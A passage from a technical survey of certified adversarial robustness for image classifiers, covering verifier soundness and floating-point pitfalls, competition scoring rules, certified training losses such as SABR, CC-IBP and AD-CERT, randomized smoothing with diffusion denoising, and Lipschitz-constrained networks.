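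The vision transformers classify CIFAR-10 images under perturbations of up to ε = 1/255. Transformers contain functions such as softmax, which cannot be split into two linear pieces as a ReLU can. α,β-CROWN handles these functions with GenBaB, which extends branch and bound to general nonlinear functions.

A tool called ACT received credit for proving all 200 transformer instances, many in about a second each, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. This is hard to reconcile with ACT's results elsewhere, such as 35 proofs on CIFAR-100. The benchmark could not easily expose false proofs, because its designers had removed every image on which PGD succeeded with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's result might be correct, but the absence of a counterexample is weak evidence for it.

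### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most verification theory treats a network as a function of real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round the rest. In common 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 when calculated from left to right, because the first sum rounds back to 16,777,216. Subtracting first gives 1. So the same network can produce slightly different logits on two machines that add numbers in different orders, and a verifier's calculations also contain rounding errors.

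Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that an attacker can exploit rounding errors in a complete verifier. They constructed adversarial examples for images that the verifier had declared robust, by looking for cases where the margin was so close to zero that rounding decided its sign. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues designed networks whose large weights made a complete verifier give wrong answers. Such a network can contain a backdoor that the verifier misses.

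Jia and Rinard's attack needs a margin very close to zero, so it probably changes few results in published tables. Zombori and colleagues' attack is more serious for anyone who verifies a network from an untrusted supplier. A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers claim that it is sound under floating-point arithmetic, but only when it runs on a CPU.

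### Testing verifiers for soundness

A claim of robustness is harder to check than a counterexample. In the competition, a false claim of robustness usually goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample.

SoundnessBench, designed by the α,β-CROWN team, addresses this with instances that contain hidden counterexamples. These are chosen to be hard for PGD to find, so the benchmark can catch a verifier that wrongly declares an instance robust even when ordinary attacks fail. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50 instances, while NeuralSAT declared 12 of them robust and CORA, a tool from Munich, declared 18 robust. Of the 60 instances in 2026, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45, Vibecheck for 39, NeuralSAT for 13 and PyRAT for 7. α,β-CROWN also gave its only wrong answer of the regular track on this benchmark and lost first place because of it, although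 it had solved the most instances.

Another benchmark translates 100 logic puzzles into ReLU networks, much as Katz and colleagues did in their proof of NP-completeness. Half of the puzzles have a solution, and the organisers know in advance which ones.

### Which counterexamples count

In 2025, the organisers found that rounding made some counterexamples work on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the competition twice, once requiring an exact violation and once allowing a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. Some tools' scores differed greatly between the two. On CIFAR-100, NNV came first under the exact rule, with credit for 190 proofs. With the tolerance, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong and its score fell to zero.

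Under the exact rule, different tools also received credit for contradictory answers. On the sentence classifiers, α,β-CROWN received credit for counterexamples in 647 of 1,080 instances, so at most 433 could be robust. SobolBox still received credit for 795 proofs of robustness, although it estimates output ranges from samples and its developer describes its proofs as unsound. The tolerant rule counted 403 of its answers as wrong.

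A tolerance has its own drawback, because it changes the question. If the smallest margin in the ball is 0.00005, the prediction is robust, but a rule that forgives errors of up to 10⁻⁴ would accept a counterexample. The organisers adopted a compromise for 2026. The input must lie exactly within the permitted set, and a fixed version of standard software computes the network's output:

- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample earns full points and counts against any tool that claimed a proof.
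- If it violates the property only with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, it still earns full points but cannot be used against other tools.

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference software also rounds, so results in borderline cases can still depend on how a machine runs the network. Their longer-term goal is for verifiers to produce proofs of robustness that a separate program can check.

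## 2022 to 2026: training losses that combine attacks with interval bounds

Networks trained with interval bound propagation (IBP) are easy to verify but misclassify many ordinary images, while adversarially trained networks are more accurate but verifiers usually can't prove them robust. Since 2022, the strongest training methods for ReLU networks have combined the two approaches and relied on branch-and-bound verifiers to prove robustness where interval bounds can't.

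### Training without a sound bound

Wong and Kolter, and later Gowal and colleagues, trained networks on an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and could then certify them with the same bound. But a complete verifier uses only the finished weights, so its proofs are valid however the network was trained. The training loss can therefore underestimate the worst case without making any certificate false. Training only has to produce a network that is accurate, robust and simple enough for the verifier to handle.

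Balunović and Vechev introduced COLT, an early method of this kind, in 2020. It trains a network in stages. At each stage, it computes a relaxation, which is a set containing every value that one hidden layer can take for images in the ball. It then uses an attack to search this set for the values with the highest loss, and trains the later layers on them. Because the set can also contain values that no image in the ball produces, this attack can reach a higher loss than one on the pixels.

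IBP-R, from 2022, attacks the pixels as usual, but over a larger region, and adds a penalty that makes the network easier to verify. Each unstable ReLU with input bounds ℓ and u adds u · |ℓ| to the penalty, which is twice the area of the unit's triangle relaxation, while stable units add nothing. For example, a unit whose input ranges from −1 to 2 adds 2.

On CIFAR-10, IBP-R, like COLT, certified more images than IBP at ε = 2/255 but fewer at 8/255. At 8/255, it certified 27.6% of images, compared with 35.0% for IBP, according to results collected in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023).

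### SABR: a small box around an attack

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, introduced SABR, short for Small Adversarial Bounding Regions. It computes interval bounds for only a small part of the perturbation ball:

1. Run PGD to find a point in the ball with a high loss.
2. Choose a smaller radius τ = λε, where λ is between 0 and 1.
3. Move the attack point inwards, if necessary, until a box of radius τ around it fits inside the ball.
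4. Propagate this small box with IBP and compute the cross-entropy from the resulting margins.

The second network worked by hand in the section on IBP shows the effect. Its margin is h₁ − h₂, which equals 2x₂, and the image has x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2. With ε = 0.1, the true minimum of the margin is 0.2, while IBP on the whole ball gives a lower bound of 0. An attack lowers x₂ to 0.1. With λ = 0.1, the small box has a radius of 0.01, so its centre moves to x₂ = 0.11 to stay inside the ball. The first hidden unit then lies between 0.69 and 0.73 and the second between 0.47 and 0.51, so the margin on the small box is at least 0.18, which is much closer to the true minimum.

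The result is not a sound bound for the whole ball. If the attack had failed and stayed at x₂ = 0.2, the small box would have given 0.36, well above the true minimum.

Shrinking the box by a factor of ten can shrink the final intervals by much more than a factor of ten. A ReLU leaves the radius of a tiny interval unchanged if the unit is active and reduces it to zero if the unit is inactive, so on average a ReLU layer multiplies the radius by the share of active units. For very wide intervals, almost every unit is unstable and the multiplier is about one half. Müller and colleagues found that trained networks have more inactive than active units, and proved that the average output radius of a ReLU then grows more than proportionally with its input radius. For example, if one unit in five is active, a layer multiplies a tiny radius by 0.2 and a huge one by 0.5. Over six layers, the combined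 multipliers differ by a factor of about 240.

### TAPS: intervals first, then an attack

TAPS, which Yuhao Mao and others introduced in 2023, splits the network into two parts instead of dividing the ball of allowed inputs. IBP computes a box containing the first part's possible outputs, and an attack then searches that box for the values that raise the loss most. The box is usually too large, which makes the loss estimate too high, but the attack may miss the worst point, which partly offsets this error.

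Suppose the same image passes through two hidden layers, with

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

g₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂), g₂ = ReLU(h₁ − h₂)

and that the margin is g₁ − g₂. IBP puts h₁ between 0.6 and 1.0 and h₂ between 0.2 and 0.6. Continuing with IBP puts g₁ between 0.8 and 1.6 and g₂ between 0 and 0.8, so the bound on the margin is 0. TAPS stops the intervals after the first layer. Inside the box for h₁ and h₂, the margin equals 2h₂, so the attack finds its minimum of 0.4 at h₂ = 0.2. This is also the true minimum, because the image with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3 reaches it. In larger networks, some points in the box correspond to no real image, and the attack can still land on them.

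STAPS starts TAPS from SABR's small box. Both TAPS and STAPS are slow because they attack the second part of the network separately for each class. With eight attack steps and the ten classes of CIFAR-10, this takes as long as about 90 ordinary training passes through the second part, according to Melis and colleagues' formula. SABR takes about ten ordinary passes through the whole network.

### Expressive losses

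De Palma and colleagues argued that the successful methods share one property, which they called expressivity. A family of losses is expressive if it has a parameter α between 0 and 1 such that

- at α = 0, the loss equals the loss at the point an attack finds;
- at α = 1, it equals the upper bound from a relaxation such as IBP;
- in between, it lies between those two values and rises continuously with α.

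SABR satisfies this definition with λ in the role of α. De Palma and colleagues then designed simpler expressive losses, of which the best known are CC-IBP, for "convex combinations", and MTL-IBP, for "multi-task learning". CC-IBP mixes the margins and then computes the loss:

CC-IBP = loss of [ (1 − α) · attack margin + α · IBP margin ]

MTL-IBP computes the two losses first and then mixes them:

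MTL-IBP = (1 − α) · attack loss + α · IBP loss

A third version, Exp-IBP, mixes the logarithms of the losses, so it multiplies the attack loss raised to the power 1 − α by the IBP loss raised to the power α.

Take two classes, an attack margin of 1, an IBP margin of −3 and α = 0.1. The network withstands the attack, but IBP cannot prove that it is robust. The cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), which gives these values:

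| Loss | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Attack alone | ln(1 + e^(−1)) | 0.313 |
| Exp-IBP | 0.313^0.9 × 3.049^0.1 | 0.393 |
| CC-IBP | mixed margin 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so ln(1 + e^(−0.6)) | 0.438 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.9 × 0.313 + 0.1 × 3.049 | 0.587 |
| IBP alone | ln(1 + e^3) | 3.049 |

MTL-IBP is higher than CC-IBP because the cross-entropy is convex. Its graph against the margin curves upwards, so a straight line between two points on the graph lies above it. CC-IBP is the height of the graph at the mixed margin of 0.6. MTL-IBP is the weighted average of the heights at 1 and −3, which is the height of the straight line at 0.6. The argument holds for any number of classes, so MTL-IBP is never lower than CC-IBP at the same α. It is also never lower than Exp-IBP, because a weighted geometric mean cannot exceed the corresponding arithmetic mean.

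The two main losses also respond differently to the IBP margin. In the example, a small increase in that margin lowers the MTL-IBP loss at a rate of 0.095 and the CC-IBP loss at a rate of 0.035. If the attack margin were 5 instead of 1, the MTL-IBP rate would stay at 0.095, while the CC-IBP rate would fall to about 0.0015. Training with CC-IBP therefore does little to make an image verifiable once the network withstands attacks on it by a wide margin. MTL-IBP continues to push up the IBP margin for such images, so it needs a smaller α for a similar result.

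### Formula or tuning?

The simple losses matched or beat earlier ReLU methods on every benchmark De Palma and colleagues tried, but careful tuning explains much of the improvement. On TinyImageNet at ε = 1/255, CC-IBP certified 26.4% of the images, compared with 21.4% in an earlier evaluation of SABR. When De Palma and colleagues tuned SABR, it reached 25.9%. Like most groups in this field, they chose settings based on test-set results, so all of these figures are somewhat optimistic.

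Results also depend on the training procedure. In 2021, Fan and Li tried the MTL-IBP formula with α = 0.5 as a baseline, within a layer-by-layer scheme similar to COLT. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the IBP bound certified 26.2% of the images for their network and 34.6% for De Palma and colleagues' network, which was trained with the same formula and α. De Palma and colleagues attribute the difference to the layer-by-layer scheme and to their use of Shi and colleagues' initial weights and regulariser.

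The similar results of four expressive losses suggest that the exact formula matters little, but showing that expressivity is necessary would require a comparison with losses that lack it. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) makes such a comparison by retuning IBP-R, which is not expressive. On TinyImageNet, IBP-R certified 26.0% of the images on average, compared with 26.4% to 26.5% for SABR, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP, a difference within the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, IBP-R was at least 2 points behind the others at 2/255, and its published result at 8/255 was far worse. A loss that can move all the way to IBP seems most useful at large radii.

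### Is the worst-case loss the right target?

Müller and colleagues argued that SABR succeeds partly because its small box gives a close estimate of the worst-case loss, without the errors of IBP on the full ball. De Palma and colleagues tested this explanation on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with SABR, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP at five values of α for each radius, using 80% of the training images. On 100 of the remaining images, they compared the training loss with a tight upper bound on the worst-case loss, which they computed by running branch and bound for 15 seconds per rival class.

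The networks with the lowest sum of standard loss and branch-and-bound loss were not always those with the most accurate training loss. Their training loss was too high on average at 2/255 and too low at 8/255. The result at 2/255 is clearer because the branch-and-bound loss is never below the true worst-case loss, so a training loss above it must also overestimate the true loss. Evidently, a good training loss has to do something other than estimate the worst case, such as keep the network verifiable.

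In practice, the attack loss is not always a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because the attack may search a larger ball than the one in which the network has to be robust. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma uses a ball 2.1 times as large for the attack, following the earlier work on expressive losses.

### Why a smaller α helps at first

Lowering α weakens the penalty on wide intervals. This constrains the weights less, so standard accuracy and accuracy under attack usually rise. Certified accuracy also rises as more images become robust, as long as the verifier can still prove robustness for most of them. Below some value of α, the network has too many unstable units for branch and bound to finish in time, and certified accuracy falls sharply even though the network may withstand attacks better than before.

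Suppose a network trained with a large α is robust on 58 of 100 images, and the verifier can prove this for 56 of them. A smaller α might raise these numbers to 68 and 64. An even smaller α might give a network that is robust on 71 images, but the verifier can prove this for only 20. Certified accuracy would then fall by 44 points while true robustness rose by 3.

At α = 0, the loss reduces to adversarial training, and the intervals stay far too wide. Mao and colleagues measured propagation tightness and found that, for SABR, it depended mainly on the size of the small box and much less on ε.

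A small α can have a large effect because the IBP margins of such networks can be very negative. With an attack margin of 1, an IBP margin of −300 and α = 0.01, the mixed margin in CC-IBP is about −2 and the loss is 2.14, so the IBP margin dominates the loss with only one per cent of the weight.

The best α depends on the radius and the verifier. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma and colleagues found the best compromise at about 0.01 for CC-IBP, between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP, and near 0.1 for Exp-IBP. At 8/255, where branch and bound is less effective, it was about 0.5 for all three. An even larger α is generally better when verification can use only IBP bounds.

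De Palma later found that the first study had not tried small enough values of α on larger datasets. On ImageNet at 64×64 pixels and ε = 1/255, lowering α for CC-IBP from 0.05 to 0.005 and doubling the number of units in the last hidden layer raised standard accuracy from 19.6% to 25.9% and certified accuracy from 11.9% to 13.7%. Melis and colleagues tried eight values of α from 0.05 down to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet and saw the full rise and fall.

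### CC-Dist: matching a teacher's features

Two methods from 2026 add knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. Both use an adversarially trained teacher to help train a verifiable student with the same architecture. The teacher is more accurate than the student, with and without attacks, but almost impossible to certify at most of the radii tested.

In De Palma's method, CC-Dist, the student imitates the teacher's features, the values that enter the last layer. The training loss is the CC-IBP loss plus a penalty for mismatched features. For each feature, the method computes two mixed values:

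low = (1 − α) · student's value under attack + α · IBP lower bound

high = (1 − α) · student's value under attack + α · IBP upper bound

The penalty is the squared distance between the teacher's value on the unperturbed image and the mixed value further from it. Suppose the student's value under attack is 2, its IBP bounds are 0 and 10, and α = 0.1. The mixed values are then 1.8 and 2.8. If the teacher's value is 2.5, the larger distance is 0.7 and the penalty is 0.49. Training can reduce the penalty by moving the student's feature towards the teacher's or by narrowing the interval.

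De Palma trained each network six times with and without the teacher. The table gives average accuracies.

| Dataset and ε | Standard, CC-IBP | Standard, CC-Dist | Certified, CC-IBP | Certified, CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% | 81.59% | 63.51% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% | 55.18% | 34.89% | 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% | 43.86% | 26.45% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet 64×64, 1/255 | 26.41% | 28.62% | 13.56% | 14.12% |

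Every gain except the one in certified accuracy at 8/255 is larger than the uncertainty in the averages. But training the teacher and the student takes longer than training with CC-IBP alone, by almost 70% on TinyImageNet.

De Palma also changed one part of the method at a time, adjusting the strength of the penalty where necessary. These are results from single runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255:

| Version | Standard | Certified |
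|---|---|---|
| CC-Dist | 81.55% | 64.60% |
| Student's features from unperturbed images only | 81.52% | 64.50% |
| Teacher's features from attacked images | 81.39% | 64.15% |
| Outputs instead of features | 80.61% | 63.65% |
| Features from an earlier layer | 80.84% | 63.11% |
| Teacher without adversarial training | 81.48% | 62.52% |
| No teacher (CC-IBP) | 79.51% | 63.50% |

The teacher had to be robust, since a normally trained teacher left certified accuracy lower than no teacher at all. Matching the features only on unperturbed images worked almost as well as using attacks and intervals in the penalty, and the difference of 0.1 points is too small to interpret from single runs. On TinyImageNet, a residual network was more accurate than the usual teacher, but its student did worse on both measures.

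### AD-CERT: matching a teacher's probabilities

AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, keeps the teacher out of the interval bounds. It takes the MTL-IBP loss and replaces the attack loss with a distillation term:

AD-CERT = (1 − α) · KL(teacher on the original image ‖ student on the attacked image) + α · IBP loss

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of class probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are equal. Melis and colleagues show that for a given attacked image, the KL term has the same gradient as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels. For each logit, this gradient is the student's probability minus the teacher's.

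Ordinary labels give the correct class a target probability of 1, which the student can approach only by increasing its margins without limit. The teacher's probabilities set a finite target margin. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, that margin is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. A student with an attack margin of 1 gives the correct class a probability of 0.731. The gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to that class's logit then has magnitude 1 − 0.731 = 0.269, compared with 0.8 − 0.731 = 0.069 for the distillation term. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother and easier to combine with IBP.

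The distillation term is not a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so AD-CERT does not meet the formal definition of an expressive loss. It still certified slightly more images than earlier ReLU methods on all five benchmarks that Melis and colleagues used, which is further evidence that a training method can do well without meeting that definition.

Melis and colleagues first tested distillation without IBP. They measured empirical robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that needs no manual tuning. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher's accuracy was 88.7% on unperturbed images and 72.4% under AutoAttack. A student trained to reproduce the teacher's probabilities only on unperturbed images reached 89.9% and 30.7%. A student trained to reproduce them on attacked images roughly matched the teacher on both measures, with 88.6% and 73.6%.

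They then varied the full method on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Version | Standard | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.85% |
| Teacher without adversarial training | 53.31% | 36.34% | 35.37% |
| Teacher also sees the attacked image | 51.79% | 35.84% | 35.03% |
| CC-IBP, no teacher | 53.80% | 35.57% | 34.80% |

Even with a normally trained teacher, certified accuracy was higher than with CC-IBP. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the soft targets themselves rather than from the teacher's robustness. The differences are small, but AD-CERT's results varied little. Over three runs, its certified accuracy averaged 35.78% with a spread of 0.15 points, while MTL-IBP averaged 35.05% with a spread of 0.90 points.

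### AD-CERT against CC-Dist

For a controlled comparison, Melis and colleagues trained AD-CERT and CC-Dist with the same teacher, software, settings and verifier:

| Dataset and ε | Method | Standard | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.38% | 65.20% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.04% | 69.97% | 59.80% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.49% | 36.46% | 35.60% |
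| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 54.32% | 35.69% | 34.55% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 41.38% | 30.68% | 27.68% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.79% | 32.66% | 23.57% |

AD-CERT had higher certified accuracy than CC-Dist in every setting, by up to 5.4 points, while CC-Dist always had higher standard accuracy. But the largest gaps depend on how well Melis and colleagues reproduced CC-Dist. De Palma had reported certified accuracies for CC-Dist of 64.60% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 27.88% on TinyImageNet. Compared with those figures, AD-CERT leads by only 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and has no lead on TinyImageNet.

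The reproduced CC-Dist network at 2/255 was about as robust to AutoAttack as De Palma's (70.0% compared with 70.7%), but it was harder to verify. About 10% of the images were neither broken by an attack nor certified, compared with 6% for De Palma's. Melis and colleagues name the teacher as the main remaining difference and acknowledge that further tuning might narrow the gap. They tested the choice of teacher only at 8/255, where it changed CC-Dist's certified accuracy by about one percentage point. The two groups also used different verification software and time limits, which could explain some of the gap.

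Comparing methods at equal settings can be unfair, because the same α can give two methods different trade-offs between accuracy and verifiability. CC-Dist may need a larger α with this teacher. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* raises the same objection to comparing methods at a single setting.

The two groups also disagreed about what a student should copy, with De Palma finding features better than outputs and Melis and colleagues finding the reverse. However, they tested different losses. De Palma's output loss applied the divergence to margins that already included the IBP bounds, whereas AD-CERT applies it only to the student's outputs under attack. AD-CERT's advantage may therefore come as much from keeping the teacher separate from the intervals as from copying outputs.

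## 2019 to 2026: randomized smoothing and Lipschitz-constrained networks

Most of the certificates described so far come from bounds that a verifier propagates through an ordinary network, unit by unit. On ImageNet, networks trained with such bounds have been certifiably robust on only a small share of images, even at 64×64 pixels. Two other approaches don't track individual units. Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box and takes a vote over its predictions on noisy copies of the image. Lipschitz-constrained networks have weights that keep the logits from changing faster than a known rate. De Palma notes that both are most effective for perturbations measured in ℓ2. Most of the results described so far used ℓ∞.

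### A vote over noisy images

Randomized smoothing starts from any classifier f, the base classifier, and builds a new one from it:

g(x) = the class that f is most likely to assign to x + noise

The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and is independent for each pixel value. All guarantees apply to the smoothed classifier g, not to f.

Lecuyer and colleagues proposed this as a certified defence and used it to train the first certified classifier for full-size ImageNet photographs, but their guarantee was loose. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible one. Suppose that f assigns the most likely class with probability at least pA and every other class with probability at most pB. Then g keeps its prediction for every perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

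R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(pA) is 1.28, Φ⁻¹(pB) is −1.28, and R is about 0.64.

The proof looks for the least favourable base classifier. With two classes, all we know is that f chooses class A for 90% of the noisy copies of x. An attacker moves the image by δ, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Cohen and colleagues show that the share of class A falls most if f has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ, in which case it becomes

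Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

In the example, class A keeps at least 61% of the votes under a perturbation of size 0.5, and 50% under one of size 0.64. Because f might have such a boundary, pA and pB alone are not enough to prove a larger radius.

Brau and colleagues point out that this is in effect a Lipschitz bound. Φ⁻¹ of each smoothed class probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance. The noise level σ sets this constant, so smoothing doesn't require the bound on the network's gradient that Hein and Andriushchenko used.

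### Sampling, confidence and cost

The exact value of pA is out of reach for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and pick the most common class.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often that class appears.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on pA that is wrong with probability at most 0.1%, and use 1 − pA as the upper bound on pB.
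4. If the bound on pA is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(pA). Otherwise, abstain.

If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the certified radius at σ = 0.5 is about 0.63, slightly below the ideal 0.64. If 900 of 1,000 agree, it is about 0.56.

Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the confidence bound on pA is only 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Certified accuracy therefore drops to zero at a radius of about 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.9 for σ = 0.5.

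Certifying one image on a single graphics processor took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the classifier abstained on 12% of the images. An attacker can make it abstain more often by finding perturbations that bring the vote close to a tie.

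The 0.1% risk applies to each image, so a test on 10,000 images could produce up to ten false certificates on average. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) consider this unacceptable where security is critical, and add that lowering the risk takes many more samples. The second point seems overstated, because when the classifier gives every noisy copy the same label, cutting the risk from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the samples needed for the same radius. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to the confidence level. The total amount of computation is a stronger objection, and it explains why most researchers certify only 500 or 1,000 ImageNet images.

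### Training for noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if f classifies noisy images correctly. Ordinary training does not include such images, so Cohen and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the training data. A larger σ allows larger radii but destroys more of the image. On ImageNet, standard accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.

Later groups improved the training. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) describes an attack on the smoothed classifier itself and uses it for adversarial training. This raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 from 49% to 56% on ImageNet and from 43% to 57.6% on CIFAR-10, according to the results that Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues collected in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022).

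### Removing the noise with a diffusion model

In 2020, researchers placed a specially trained denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. Carlini and colleagues later also denoised the images and left the classifier unchanged, but they used a ready-made diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove Gaussian noise of many different strengths.

A diffusion model is trained on images of the form √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise, where a falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise gets stronger. Relative to the image, this noise has variance (1 − a)/a. To smooth with a given σ, one sets a so that (1 − a)/a = σ², which gives a = 0.8 for σ = 0.5 on the model's own pixel scale. One then scales the noisy image by √a, runs the denoiser once, and labels the result with an ordinary classifier. The theorem applies unchanged because the denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier.

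A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise in hundreds of small steps and adding a little fresh noise after each. Carlini and colleagues found that this process adds sharp details that weren't in the original and can turn an object into something else. A single step gives a blurry picture that is usually more faithful to the original. A newer sampler that takes several steps without fresh noise did better still, but needed 35 passes through the diffusion model for each noisy copy.

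The table gives certified accuracies on full-size ImageNet photographs, all from Carlini and colleagues' comparison.

| ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Best other method | Diffusion denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 57.0% | 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 44.6% | 54.3% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 39.8% | 38.1% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 30.4% | 29.5% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 23.4% | 13.1% |

Carlini and colleagues state that their method beats all others up to a radius of 2, but by their own figures it leads only at 0.5 and 1.0. They suspect that the diffusion model adds false content when the noise is strong. Their sample size probably also hurt the result at the largest radius. They used only 10,000 noisy copies per ImageNet image, so at σ = 1 and the usual confidence level, about 9,997 must get the same label to certify a radius of 3. With 100,000 copies, about 99.9% would be enough.

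On CIFAR-10, the classifier fine-tuned on denoised images reached a certified accuracy of 79.3% at a radius of 0.25, 65.5% at 0.5 and 35.5% at 1.0. It had been pretrained on a much larger set of photographs. A smaller classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 63.8% at 0.5, so the additional data explain little of the gain at that radius. The denoiser and classifier together processed 825 images per second, so each certificate took about two minutes.

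### Smoothing in 2025 and 2026

Denoised images still differ from the photographs the classifier was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) searches for the most harmful of these differences and trains the classifier on them. It reports the best certified accuracy so far for diffusion denoising.

Another line of work tries to reduce the sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a method that calculates the effect of the noise on a linear approximation of the network, which makes certification almost ten times as fast. On CIFAR-10, for perturbations measured in ℓ1 (the sum of all absolute changes), its certified accuracy falls only from 84.3% at a radius of 0.5 to 76.1% at 3.0, while that of the best earlier method falls from 69.8% to 29.2%. But a linear approximation can differ from the real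 network, and unless the calculation also bounds that error, the radius is only an estimate, like CLEVER's scores.

### A margin divided by a known constant

Lipschitz-constrained networks avoid sampling altogether. If a network's logits, taken together as one vector, change by at most L per unit of ℓ2 distance, the prediction is stable for every perturbation smaller than

margin / (√2 · L)

where the margin is measured against the runner-up class. The √2 appears because an attacker can lower one logit and raise another at the same time. If the vector of logits moves by 1, each of the two can move by 1/√2, so the margin shrinks by 2/√2 = √2. With a margin of 1.5 and L = 1, the certified radius is 1.5/√2, or about 1.06. One pass through the network gives both the prediction and the certificate.

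The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on L, but Hein and Andriushchenko had expected such bounds to be too coarse for ordinary deep networks. A linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch any input. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, even if together they stretch no input by that much.

A large margin is little evidence of robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known. Brau and colleagues found that an ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2 on one CIFAR-10 image, but a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 0.07 was enough to reduce it to zero. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

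Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, combine smoothing with constrained layers. They prove that each block of their network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2 and conclude that any stack of blocks does too. This doesn't follow from the product rule, which gives an upper bound of 4 for two blocks and 1,024 for ten, so certificates that rely on a constant of 2 need another proof.

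### Orthogonal layers

To keep the product tight, designers use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every input. Each layer then has a constant of exactly 1, and no layer shrinks the signal on its way to the logits. Brau and colleagues divide the ways of obtaining such weights into three groups:

- *Penalties.* The training loss includes the squared size of WᵀW − I, which is zero for an orthogonal matrix. The weights end up only approximately orthogonal, so the constant is not exactly 1.
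- *Formulas.* The trainer adjusts an unrestricted matrix, and a fixed formula turns it into an orthogonal one.
- *Restricted steps.* The trainer starts from an orthogonal matrix and only takes steps that keep it orthogonal.

The ReLU activation function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it discards negative inputs and so shrinks differences between images. Many Lipschitz-constrained networks instead use MaxMin, which sorts units in pairs. For example, it turns (2, 5) into (5, 2), keeping both values.

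Convolutional layers are harder to constrain, because making each small filter orthogonal doesn't make the whole layer orthogonal. A common solution is to apply a Fourier transform, which turns the convolution into a separate matrix multiplication for each frequency, and then make each of those matrices orthogonal. The standard attention layers in transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

Software errors can still invalidate the certificate. Many programs estimate the spectral norm with an iteration that approaches it from below. If the iteration stops early, L is too small and every certified radius is too large. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and others found exploitable flaws in GloRo, a widely used certifier. In one demonstration, GloRo certified 98.42% of the MNIST test set at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that radius.

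### BRONet

Some formulas for orthogonal layers require long iterative approximations, which take time and can leave the result not quite orthogonal. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use one that needs no iteration:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

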